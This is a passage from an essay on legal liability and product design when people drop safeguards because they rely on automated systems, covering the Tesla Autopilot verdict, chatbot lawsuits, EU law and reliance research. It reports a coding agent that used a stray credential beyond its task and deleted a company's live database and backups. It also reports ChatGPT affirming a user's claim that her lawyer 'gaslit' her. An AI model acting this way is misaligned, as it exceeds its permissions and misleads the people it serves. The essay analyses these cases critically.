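Someone who drops a check would ideally know how often the system fails at the task, what the check used to catch, and how hard it would be to restore. Few users know any of this. The Turkish students who practised with a chatbot didn't realize they had learned less. But requiring full knowledge would be too strict, since people also rely on accountants without knowing their error rates. It seems enough for the user to understand that she is taking a risk and how serious it might be. If a developer has read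 that an automated reviewer missed 11 percent of planted dangerous commands and still relies on it to protect her only copy of a database, that choice should count against her when fault is divided.

Whether a choice counts is harder to judge when the provider helped to produce it. Influence alone cannot cancel a choice, because every advertisement influences people and nobody would then be responsible for anything. The answer seems to depend on whether the influence improved the person's understanding of the risk, as accurate figures do, or worsened it, as a false assurance does. The patient in *Darnley* was not to blame for leaving the hospital because he had been given a false assurance. English courts go further if the falsehood is deliberate, and do not reduce damages for deceit even if the victim was careless. A default conveys no information about the risk, so a user who never changed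 one has hardly made a choice.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

The most important American verdict on these questions concerns a Tesla Model S. On 25 April 2019, its owner, George McGee, left work in Boca Raton, Florida, to drive 100 miles home. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, he was on the phone to an airline, trying to book a flight. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes what happened next.

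Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that type of road, so McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. The car kept steering, but about a minute before the crash the display showed a message that cruise control would not brake. McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a T-junction. The car's sensors detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but the car neither sounded an alarm nor applied its emergency brakes. It ran the stop sign and hit the Tahoe, which struck the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo suffered severe injuries.

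McGee told the emergency operator that he had dropped his phone and hadn't been looking. He agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, a distance that takes 11 seconds to cover at 62 mph. He had also known that it was his job to watch for stop signs, but he testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and expected it to stop for a parked car. So he believed that Autopilot would catch his mistake if he didn't watch the road.

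### Design, marketing and a divided verdict

Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla, arguing that the company had built and sold a system that made drivers like McGee careless. Tesla's manual restricted automatic steering to limited-access highways, but the software let drivers use it elsewhere. The plaintiffs said General Motors already used mapping to keep its system off unsuitable roads. Tesla's car could evidently tell roads apart too, at least roughly, since it applied the lower speed limit to this one.

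The plaintiffs also criticised how the car monitored its driver, McGee. After repeated warnings for inattention, it gave him a "strikeout" and turned Autopilot off, but he could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive. McGee collected 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the final trip. Tesla therefore had a record of his own inattention, not just evidence of a general pattern. One of the plaintiffs' experts thought a longer suspension would have prevented the crash.

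The marketing evidence was less closely connected to McGee. A Tesla commercial had claimed that the person in the driver's seat was there only "for legal reasons". Two days before the crash, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the car would need to check for hands on the wheel for perhaps another six months. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself. Nothing showed that McGee had seen the commercial or heard Musk, though he had probably watched online videos, including one of people driving with their hands off the wheel.

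Tesla replied that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom ruled that the question was instead whether an ordinary person would find it obviously dangerous to rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and she thought Tesla's own claims made that debatable. She also refused to treat McGee as the sole cause, because an injury can have several causes. According to Fortune (2025), she dismissed the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation. The claims about design and warnings went to a jury.

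In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee 67 percent. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled. In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports.

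The plaintiffs' case was weakest on causation. Their experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot, and other drivers run that stop sign without it. Still, most people would hesitate to feel around on the floor at 62 mph if they had to keep the car in its lane themselves. That is a plausible inference, not a finding, but Bloom held that the plaintiffs did not need certainty to put the question to a jury.

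### The appeal

In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that no car in the world could have prevented the crash in 2019, and that McGee alone caused it by overriding the safety features. It also complained that the jury had valued Angulo's injuries at $70 million, although his lawyers had asked for $54 million. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, has not yet ruled on the appeal.

Several business groups support Tesla. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), they argue that the verdict creates a perverse incentive, because Tesla could have reduced its liability by offering no driver assistance at all. The plaintiffs said the car needed mapping limits and a camera watching the driver only because it had Autopilot. The groups add that some of the missing features have drawbacks. For example, a car that brakes for objects outside its lane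 may also brake for things that aren't there, and the car behind may hit it.

The point about braking is a good one, and it would be unfair to judge a 2019 car by later technology. But the incentive argument works better against a rule that penalises any missing feature than against a claim that Autopilot itself made the driver less attentive, because a car without Autopilot would not have had that effect. The fair comparison is with the same car, sold with Autopilot either confined to suitable roads or suspended for longer when drivers keep ignoring warnings. Neither change would have disadvantaged careful drivers on highways.

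Tesla's supporters may do better on punitive damages, which Florida caps at three times compensatory damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and its allies calculate the cap from Tesla's 33 percent share of the compensatory damages, which gives $127.7 million. Bloom used the full $129 million, which puts the $200 million punitive award well within the limit. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group, argues for removing the punitive award entirely, citing a 2025 Florida appeal decision that refused punitive damages against Tesla on similar facts. If that argument succeeds, Tesla could still be held 33 percent at fault without owing the $200 million.

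### If the driver had sued

Benavides and Angulo had not chosen to rely on Autopilot. The verdict therefore shows that a provider can be liable to a bystander even when the user was careless, but it does not establish what a careless user can recover. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla.

*Comparative fault* means dividing responsibility for a harm by percentage among everyone who contributed to it, including the injured person. Suppose McGee had suffered a $10 million injury himself and a jury had divided the blame in the same way. In a state with "pure" comparative fault, he would recover $3.3 million. According to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), he would get nothing in most states, because their rules bar claimants who bear most of the blame. In those states, a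 claimant's recovery drops from about half of her loss at 49 percent fault to nothing at 51 percent. A few states still bar anyone who was at fault at all.

So a rule that supposedly only reduces damages can have the same effect as denying that the provider owed a duty. Whether it does can depend on which state's law applies. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor has sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice made him delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. California has pure comparative fault, while since 2023 Florida has barred most claimants who are more than half to blame from recovering anything. If a jury assigned him the same share of blame as McGee, he could recover a third of his loss under California law but nothing under Florida law.

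### The lawyer who said no

In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, a user chose to drop a safeguard, but the company that had to deal with the consequences is the one suing. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, sets out the allegations. In January 2024 Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with her employer's insurer. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening it, and he reminded her that she had signed a release that ruled this out. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and it agreed that he had. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write more than 60 court filings across two lawsuits, including one filing that cited a case that does not exist.

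The insurer, Nippon Life, is suing OpenAI in Illinois for interfering with the settlement, aiding an abuse of the legal process, and practising law without a licence. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. It describes ChatGPT as a helpful tool for people who cannot afford a lawyer, and argues that a program that predicts text cannot have the knowledge or intent that aiding and interference require. Nippon replies that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the model, and alleges that OpenAI knew of the chats through its monitoring. The motion was still pending in October 2026, and no ruling has been reported since.

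OpenAI can praise ChatGPT's legal work and also call it a mere predictor of words without contradicting itself, as Kalish accuses it of doing. A calculator does excellent arithmetic without intending anything. But ChatGPT's lack of intent doesn't clear OpenAI, because a company can have intentions even if its product has none. Nippon has to show that OpenAI intended this interference or at least knew of it.

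The case is an awkward test of induced reliance because the claims about the settlement depend on knowledge and intent rather than on a failure to take care. But the facts, if true, show that a safeguard can protect more than one person. The lawyer's refusal protected his client from pursuing a hopeless case and Nippon from having to answer it. Dela Torre's right to give up her own protection did not extend to Nippon's.

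She would have a harder time suing OpenAI herself. Her lawyer had given her the right answer, so she can't claim nobody told her. Her best reply would be that the chatbot turned her against the one person who could have corrected it. A court might hold OpenAI partly responsible for this and still assign her most of the blame, which in Illinois would bar her from recovering any damages.

### Telling users to check

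Most chatbots display a warning that they can make mistakes and that users should check important information. This warning sometimes protects the provider from liability. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because its disclaimers meant that a reasonable reader would not have taken the output as fact. The journalist had also checked the claim and had not believed it.

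Judge Bloom's ruling in the Tesla case, in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, is less favorable to providers. The car's display told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. Bloom treated these messages as instructions rather than warnings because they did not mention injury or death. By that standard, "check important information" is also closer to an instruction than a warning.

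Tesla's manual did mention death, but McGee had never opened it. In Florida that would normally defeat a claim about inadequate warnings, since people can't be misled by a text they haven't read. Bloom allowed an exception because the manual was only on the car's touchscreen and an expert had testified that it was hard to get to. A jury could decide that Tesla was to blame for McGee not reading it. A company that puts its warnings deep in its terms of service might face the same argument.

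Research on automation bias found that even a warning people read may not bring their attention back. The warning's legal value is as evidence that the user knew of the risk, whether or not it reduced that risk.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The reply linked to a page on the airline's website with the correct policy, which did not allow the discount after travel. When Air Canada refused to pay, Moffatt took it to British Columbia's small-claims tribunal.

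Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told a customer, and that he could have found the right answer elsewhere on its website. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages and deducted nothing for his failure to follow the link the chatbot gave him.

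Although the decision is well known, it binds no other court and its reasoning is narrow. Air Canada was describing its own policy, which it knew and could easily have stated correctly. A user who asks a general-purpose chatbot about Air Canada's discounts has less reason to treat the answer as the airline's word. But the tribunal's approach makes sense for any company that replaces its staff with a chatbot. Few people would expect a customer to verify what a booking clerk told him, and it would be odd to expect more of him because the company had replaced the clerk to save money.

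A term excluding liability differs from a warning because it is meant to prevent a claim regardless of what the user knew. British law does not let a business use such a term to escape liability for negligently causing death or injury. A contract also cannot bind someone who isn't a party to it, so no wording in Tesla's terms could have bound Benavides.

### Lawyers and the nearest human

Courts have been much harder on lawyers who don't check. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers submitted a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real and accepted its answer that they were. The judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must ensure their filings are accurate. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

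The result is consistent with *Moffatt*. The court and the opposing side depend on lawyers to verify their citations, and clients pay them to do it. Lawyers can look up a case in a legal database in a few minutes, without relying on ChatGPT. Moffatt, by contrast, had not promised anyone that he would check, and had no reason to suspect that he should. The judge was deciding only what the lawyers owed the court, so the fines do not settle whether OpenAI owed the lawyers anything.

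In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish objects to blaming whoever was supposed to check an automated system. She argues that when such a system fails, the nearest human gets the blame, often despite having had little control over it, and this protects the reputation of the system and its makers. She compares that person to the part of a car that crumples to protect its passengers. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly by hand in conditions for which they had little practice. The Tempe crash also fits the pattern, since the test car's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, while prosecutors brought no charges against Uber, which had removed the second operator and switched off the Volvo's own braking.

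Professionals are paid to verify, and they could hardly charge for their judgment if they could blame the software whenever they failed to use that judgment. This argument for holding them responsible is persuasive for the lawyers in *Mata*, but less so for a radiologist whose hospital doubles her caseload because it has bought an AI system. She is still paid to look at every scan, but she no longer has time to do it properly.

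A fair test is whether the person could realistically have made the check, given the time, information and attention the arrangement left them. McGee does badly on this test because he only had to look up at some point in 11 seconds. The Tempe operator had a harder task, since she had to spend hours watching a car that seldom needed her, but she made it much harder by streaming a show. A jury that divides fault by percentage can take both points into account. This works less well when nobody considers the company's share, as in a disciplinary hearing or a criminal trial of the operator alone.

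### Software as a product

An injured person who sues for negligence must first prove that the company owed her a duty of care. If software counts as a product, she can instead try to prove that it was defective. The main question is then whether the design was safe for the way people foreseeably behave, rather than whether the company owed her protection against her own choices.

American courts have only begun to accept this. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters, died by suicide. The federal judge held that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. That distinction could be hard to apply in cases where users give up safeguards. Failing to verify users' ages is plainly a matter of design, but advice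 to ignore a doctor is an expression that may also result from how the company trained the model. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will rule on the point in that case.

The user's choice also matters in product liability. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida quotes *Garcia* for the rule that a claimant's knowledge of a product's risks ends causation. In Florida, someone who understood the danger may therefore recover nothing. This is why McGee's mistaken belief about what Autopilot would do was important, even though Benavides's family, not McGee, sued.

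The European Union has gone further with its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but need not prove carelessness. In judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. Under the directive's preamble, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator losing concentration. A provider that knows its users become complacent would therefore struggle to argue that their inattention was unforeseeable. Under the preamble, a provider also cannot cure a defect simply by adding warnings.

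Several of its other rules bear on shared fault:

| Issue | Rule in the directive |
|---|---|
| The injured person was also at fault | Courts may reduce the compensation or refuse it |
| Someone else was also at fault | The company still owes the injured person the full amount |
| A contract excludes liability | The exclusion has no effect against the injured person |
| The defect comes from an update, or from a missing safety update | The company remains liable while updates are within its control |

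If a European court had found the car in *Benavides* defective, the rule on other people's fault would have made Tesla liable for all of the victims' compensation instead of 33 percent. Tesla could then have tried to recover some of the money from McGee, the driver. The manufacturer, rather than the victims, would have borne the risk that he could not pay.

The rule on updates can work against users too. According to the preamble, a person who negligently fails to install an update that would have prevented the harm may lose some or all of her compensation. That seems fair if she ignored a clear notice about a dangerous fault, but less fair if she stayed on the old version because she knew its weaknesses and had learned to check for them.

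Only individuals can claim under the directive, so Nippon Life could not. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not used only for work, and damage to data that is not used for work. It does not cover purely financial losses such as Moffatt's airfare and the taxpayer's penalty. It also does not cover the bookkeeper's lost skill unless someone is hurt as a result.

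## What reasonable care asks of designers

Under negligence law, a company that has a duty to its users must take reasonable care, which is less than every possible precaution. The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947): a defendant is careless if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. A provider can often take precautions more cheaply than its users can, because it designs the system once for all of them.

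Most of these precautions aim at *calibrated reliance*, meaning reliance that matches how reliable the system is on a given task. For example, a programmer might let an agent rename variables unsupervised but read every line of a change to the customer database. Making people more suspicious of everything would not achieve this, because they would also reject good answers.

### Confidence and its display

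The first precaution is to avoid inviting more reliance than the system's performance supports. DoNotPay invited too much through its advertising, and a provider can make the same mistake through a chatbot's tone. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that language models often sound certain whether or not they are right. This is partly because the people who rate answers during training tend to prefer confident ones.

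In 2024, Kim and colleagues tested whether people rely less on an AI system's wrong answers when it expresses uncertainty. They asked 404 people to answer medical questions, some of whom had help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Hedging can also put people off correct answers, so it helps only if the system hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong. If a chatbot hedges everything, its users will soon learn to ignore the hedges.

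Users also need to know where the system fails. A pharmacist who is warned that it often misreads handwritten doses knows to check those first. A general warning that it can make mistakes applies equally to every answer, so it gives users no reason to check one before another.

People respond to displayed confidence even when it is misleading. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess eight factual claims with help from a small language model that was wrong about half of them. Each verdict came with a percentage showing the model's certainty. Participants used the verdict 63 percent of the time when the percentage was high and 47 percent when it was low. But the researchers had balanced the claims so that the model was no more likely to be right when its certainty was high, so the percentage influenced people without helping them. A provider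 that displays a confidence figure should first check it against the model's accuracy on each type of task, which means paying for test data.

### Evidence, explanations and answering first

Checking takes less effort when the evidence is close at hand. Participants in the same experiment could open the two documents behind each verdict with a click, without leaving the page, and 64 percent opened both for every claim. In earlier studies that offered links to outside pages, 10 to 28 percent of people clicked on them. Participants in this experiment accepted correct verdicts 73 percent of the time and wrong ones 36 percent of the time.

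That is fairly good calibration, but Warren and colleagues did not test a group without the documents, so they cannot show how much the documents contributed. Their participants also had nothing else to do, and a system that is wrong half the time gives people more reason to stay alert than one that is wrong once in 500 answers.

Written explanations made no significant difference to how often people followed the verdicts, but they did reduce reading. Among people without an explanation, 83 percent opened all the documents, compared with 55 and 57 percent of those shown the two types of explanation. An explanation can also be persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer, and Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that this may give users unjustified confidence. If a designer has room for only the explanation or the evidence,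 the evidence is the better choice.

*Cognitive forcing* goes further by making people think before they can rely on the system. Usually they have to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. In the best-known experiment, published in 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to make meals lower in carbohydrates. Some had a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. One group had to answer first, another had to wait for the AI's suggestion, and a third had to ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

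More recent medical studies are less encouraging. The dermatology physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all answered alone first, yet they gave up about a third of their correct answers when the AI was wrong. Everett and colleagues found that AI helped doctors whether they saw its answer before or after giving their own. Neither study rules out a benefit from answering first. Chanda and colleagues had no group that saw the AI's answer first, and Everett and colleagues compared overall accuracy, which can hide an effect that appears only when the AI is wrong.

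Having people record their own answer before they see the AI's can be worthwhile even if it changes few decisions, because it shows what they would have done alone. A hospital could use these records to notice whether its radiologists are getting worse. Making two judgments per case takes more time, but the hospital could limit this by asking for a first answer on only one scan in 20, chosen at random.

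Designers also have to consider whether they are adding work to overruling the AI or to accepting its suggestions. People correct fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them takes more work, so a form that requires a written reason for overruling the AI, but none for accepting its suggestion, discourages people from correcting its mistakes.

### Planted errors

Airport screeners rarely see a bomb, which makes it hard to keep looking for one. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that volunteers looking for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7 percent of them when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one in 100 did.

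Airports respond with software that inserts images of guns, knives and bombs into X-rays of real bags. Screeners learn at once that an image was a test, whether they report it or miss it. This shows managers who is still paying attention and makes threats seem less rare. In later experiments, described in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that several other remedies failed. Short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback did work, and people stayed more willing to report a target afterwards. The researchers concluded that rarity makes people less willing to report a target without making them worse at seeing it. People who are more willing to report targets will also raise more false alarms.

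The closest test with an automated adviser is a small study, *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), in which Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people diagnose faults in a simulated process plant. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. Experiencing a failure seems to improve checking more than hearing that failures happen.

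An AI provider could build the same kind of test into its product by planting errors for users to catch. A pharmacist approving an AI's prescriptions would occasionally see one with a planted tenfold overdose, and the software would tell her it was a test as soon as she responded. Planted errors need strict containment, because a fake prescription that reached a patient would be worse than most of the mistakes it was meant to prevent. They also take up time and can annoy people. Anthropic's planted commands showed how little its testers caught, but the company did not test whether planting commands regularly would have made them more careful.

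### Practice without the system

A check also depends on the skill of the person doing it, and airlines have the longest experience of maintaining such skill. In 2013, after an analysis of flight data found an increase in manual handling errors, the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator to see which skills pilots lose. The pilots could still handle the aircraft reasonably well even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Practice should therefore include noticing problems and deciding what to do. For example, a bookkeeper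 would gain more from looking for an error in last month's accounts than from typing in the entries herself.

Practice without AI may not be enough to preserve a skill. The Polish endoscopists already had days without AI when their unaided detection rate fell, and nobody has shown that scheduling such days preserves a skill. The evidence is better for learners. In the Turkish school trial, the tutor that gave hints avoided the harm that the plain chatbot caused.

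Practice takes working time, and people make more mistakes while they practise. A provider can reduce this risk by running the system in the background and showing its output only after the person has finished. The provider cannot force anyone to take part, but it can offer a practice mode, tell employers which skills their staff still need, and avoid advertising to hospitals that they no longer need those skills.

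### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to the public account of its founder, Jer Crane, the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in a test environment when it hit a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume held by the hosting company Railway.

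The agent found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token for managing web addresses, but Railway's tokens also allowed deletions. The deletion took nine seconds. Railway stored each volume's backups in the volume itself, so they were deleted too, and PocketOS's latest copy elsewhere was three months old. Railway later recovered the data.

The agent should have asked first, but developers who approve almost every request might well have approved this one. Three other precautions would have worked even if nobody was paying attention. A token limited to web addresses could not have deleted the volume. A backup stored elsewhere, under a different credential, would have survived. If Railway had waited two days before carrying out deletion requests, PocketOS could have cancelled this deletion. Railway later added a delay.

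These precautions have small drawbacks. Separate backups need more storage, and narrow permissions interrupt the agent when a task legitimately needs broader ones. Companies sometimes have good reason to erase data at once. A sensible default would therefore let an agent do anything reversible without asking and require separate authority for the rest. Suppose a developer's agent runs 200 commands a day and each approval takes five seconds. Approving all of them would take her almost 17 minutes. If she only had to approve the three she could not undo, she would spend 15 seconds and be more likely to read them.

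Several companies share responsibility in this case. Cursor and Anthropic did not design Railway's tokens, and PocketOS left one where the agent could find it. But the maker of an agent can foresee that it will find stray credentials, because they are common. The maker can instruct the agent not to use any credentials that the user did not provide for the task, and test whether it complies.

### Measuring reliance after release

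Laboratory tests cannot show what people will stop doing after a year with a product, so the provider has to keep monitoring how people use it after release. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest plotting how often people rely on a system against how often it is right. If users accept 95 percent of its answers both on a task where it is right 99 percent of the time and on one where it is right only 80 percent, their reliance is not calibrated. Ibrahim and colleagues also recommend tracking whether users verify answers and measuring outcomes days or weeks later, since someone who takes bad career advice may be delighted with it at first.

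Measurement raises privacy problems, although counts of opened sources and rejected suggestions reveal much less than transcripts. It could also give a claimant evidence that the provider knew about a risk. Avoiding measurement for that reason, as a cautious lawyer might advise, is a poor choice where liability depends on what the provider ought to have known, and it leaves the provider unable to fix the problem.

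If the figures show that a protection has disappeared, the provider should help to replace it, though not necessarily in the same form. A company whose health app has led patients to stop ringing a nurse could fund a telephone line for cases the app handles badly. Replacing a protection is usually the most expensive precaution because it means paying people, so it is hardest to demand of a provider that did little to cause the loss.

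### Utah's acne pilot

In the autumn of 2026, Utah allowed an app from Nolla Health to issue first prescriptions for acne creams and gels to adults without an office visit. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it is issued. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day. In the third, a physician reviews a sample every week.

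The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a stricter first stage, in which two physicians approve each prescription, followed by less frequent reviews. To leave the first stage, a system must agree with the physicians at least 95 percent of the time over hundreds of cases. It must also never miss a "hard stop", a rule that excludes patients such as those who are pregnant or have severe acne. The office wants pilots to advance "on evidence, not on schedule". That is the right principle, but it is less clear that these benchmarks provide enough evidence.

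The small sample is one difficulty, because a system whose true rate of agreement was only 90 percent would still score 95 or more out of 100 about 6 percent of the time. It is a bigger problem for the hard stops. If only five of the first 100 patients should be turned away, a system that misses a quarter of such patients has almost a one in four chance of catching all five. Utah could solve this by testing the system with a few hundred simulated patients, such as a pregnant woman who mentions her pregnancy only in passing.

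Agreement can also come from deference. A physician who sees the AI's recommendation first may approve it for the same reasons that developers approve commands. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board about an earlier pilot, makes a better comparison by reporting that reviewers agreed with that AI about as often as they agreed with each other. Nolla reports that clinicians accept more than 96 percent of its system's recommendations. If two dermatologists working separately chose the same cream only 85 percent of the time, 96 percent would suggest that reviewers were going along with the AI. Before the first step, physicians should decide some cases without seeing the AI's answer.

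The second step, from reviewing every prescription to reviewing a sample, needs evidence about how patients fare. Acne treatments take weeks to work, so a physician who reviews a prescription the next day mostly sees the same photograph and answers that the system used. If a problem isn't visible in the photograph, the physician will miss it too. Nolla should have to follow up with patients after about three months and invite some of them to see a dermatologist in person. The in-person visits would also show whether office visits used to catch other problems, such as suspicious moles.

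Rare faults become harder to find once only a sample of prescriptions is reviewed. The office requires a sample of at least 10 percent. If the app issued 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five contained the same mistake, a random 10 percent sample would miss all five 59 percent of the time. A sample weighted towards unusual patients would be more likely to catch such mistakes with the same number of reviews.

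Utah has good arrangements for restoring physician review. After a severe adverse event, Nolla must return to full review by physicians, and patients can ask for a free consultation with one at any hour. Both depend on Nolla keeping enough physicians available after it no longer needs them every day. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical or medical harm from the AI's outputs. Yet every prescription also carries the name of a physician, who in the last stage may never have seen it and is therefore an obvious candidate for Elish's moral crumple zone.

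Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April 2026 Utah's medical board strongly recommended suspending a pilot in which the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The pilot originally advanced after 250 prescriptions in total. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now requires 250 for each group of medicines, so a good record with blood pressure tablets no longer counts as evidence about antidepressants.

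These precautions are extensive for acne cream, since a mistake with most of these treatments causes only a sore face. The case for them is that Utah is also deciding how to supervise systems that prescribe more dangerous drugs.

### What developers and the EU ask for

Developers have begun to publish rules on how their models should treat users' independence. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, is the most specific about reliance. It tells Claude not to foster reliance that is against a person's interest, and describes acceptable reliance as the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want a lesson in writing it, but probably does if she has said she wants to improve. If a person depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude may give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

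OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) makes human agency one of five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. A user's instructions are normally the best guide to that intent. The two values can conflict when a student demands the answer to an exercise, since obeying her may leave her less capable. Microsoft's draft code, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), puts human control above completing a task and requires models to accept shutdown. Those rules ensure that someone can stop the system, but not that anyone still has the skill or attention to see when it needs stopping.

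Anthropic's test is the most useful of the three for a designer, though a single conversation seldom gives a model enough evidence of what someone would endorse on reflection. All three documents deal mainly with how a model behaves, but many inducements come from the company's other decisions, such as its choice of defaults, advertising and prices.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to stay aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. They must also be able to disregard the output and stop the system. Businesses that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

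Evidence suggests that awareness is a weak remedy, since training people about automation bias did not reduce their errors of omission. The requirement that oversight be effective is more promising, because a regulator could ask a provider to prove it, for example by reporting the share of planted errors that overseers catch. But an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Most ordinary uses of a chatbot fall outside these rules.

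### Friction, choice and competition

Many users will find such precautions paternalistic. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, observe that measures to protect people often conflict with respect for their autonomy. An experienced developer who knows what an approval prompt catches should be able to turn it off on her own machine. A provider can respect her choice by leaving the prompt on by default and stating plainly what she gives up by turning it off. The objection is much weaker when someone else bears the risk. A pharmacist who dislikes planted errors has no right to avoid them if that puts her patients at risk.

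Buçinca and colleagues' participants disliked the designs that helped them most, so a company that is alone in adopting such designs may lose customers to rivals, leaving those customers with less protection than before. This is a reason to require the same minimum of every provider by law rather than rely on a voluntary code. It is also a reason to favour precautions that users hardly notice, such as separate backups, delayed deletion and an accurate confidence figure.

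How much a provider should do depends on how serious the harm could be, whether the user could undo it, and how strongly the provider encouraged her to drop the safeguard.

| Product | Likely harm | Inducement | Proportionate care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that drafts emails | Minor, usually easy to correct | It works well | Honest description; user reads the draft before sending |
| Homework assistant | Skill not learned, needs teaching later | Gives answers on request | Hints by default; occasional tests without help |
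| Coding agent with access to live data | Possibly permanent loss | Default that skips approval | Narrow permissions, delayed deletion, separate backups |
| Scan reader sold to replace a second radiologist | Missed tumour | Marketing names the safeguard | Planted cases, some readings without AI, help arranging cover |

As in Hand's test, stakes and reversibility determine which precautions are worth their cost. Who should pay for them depends more on whether the developer encouraged the user to give up the safeguard. Planted cases are equally useful to a hospital whether it dropped its second radiologist at the suggestion of the developer's sales staff or against the developer's advice. If the sales staff suggested it, the developer should build the planted cases into the product and include them in the price. If the hospital acted against the developer's advice, it should arrange and fund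 them itself.

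## Changing or withdrawing a system people depend on

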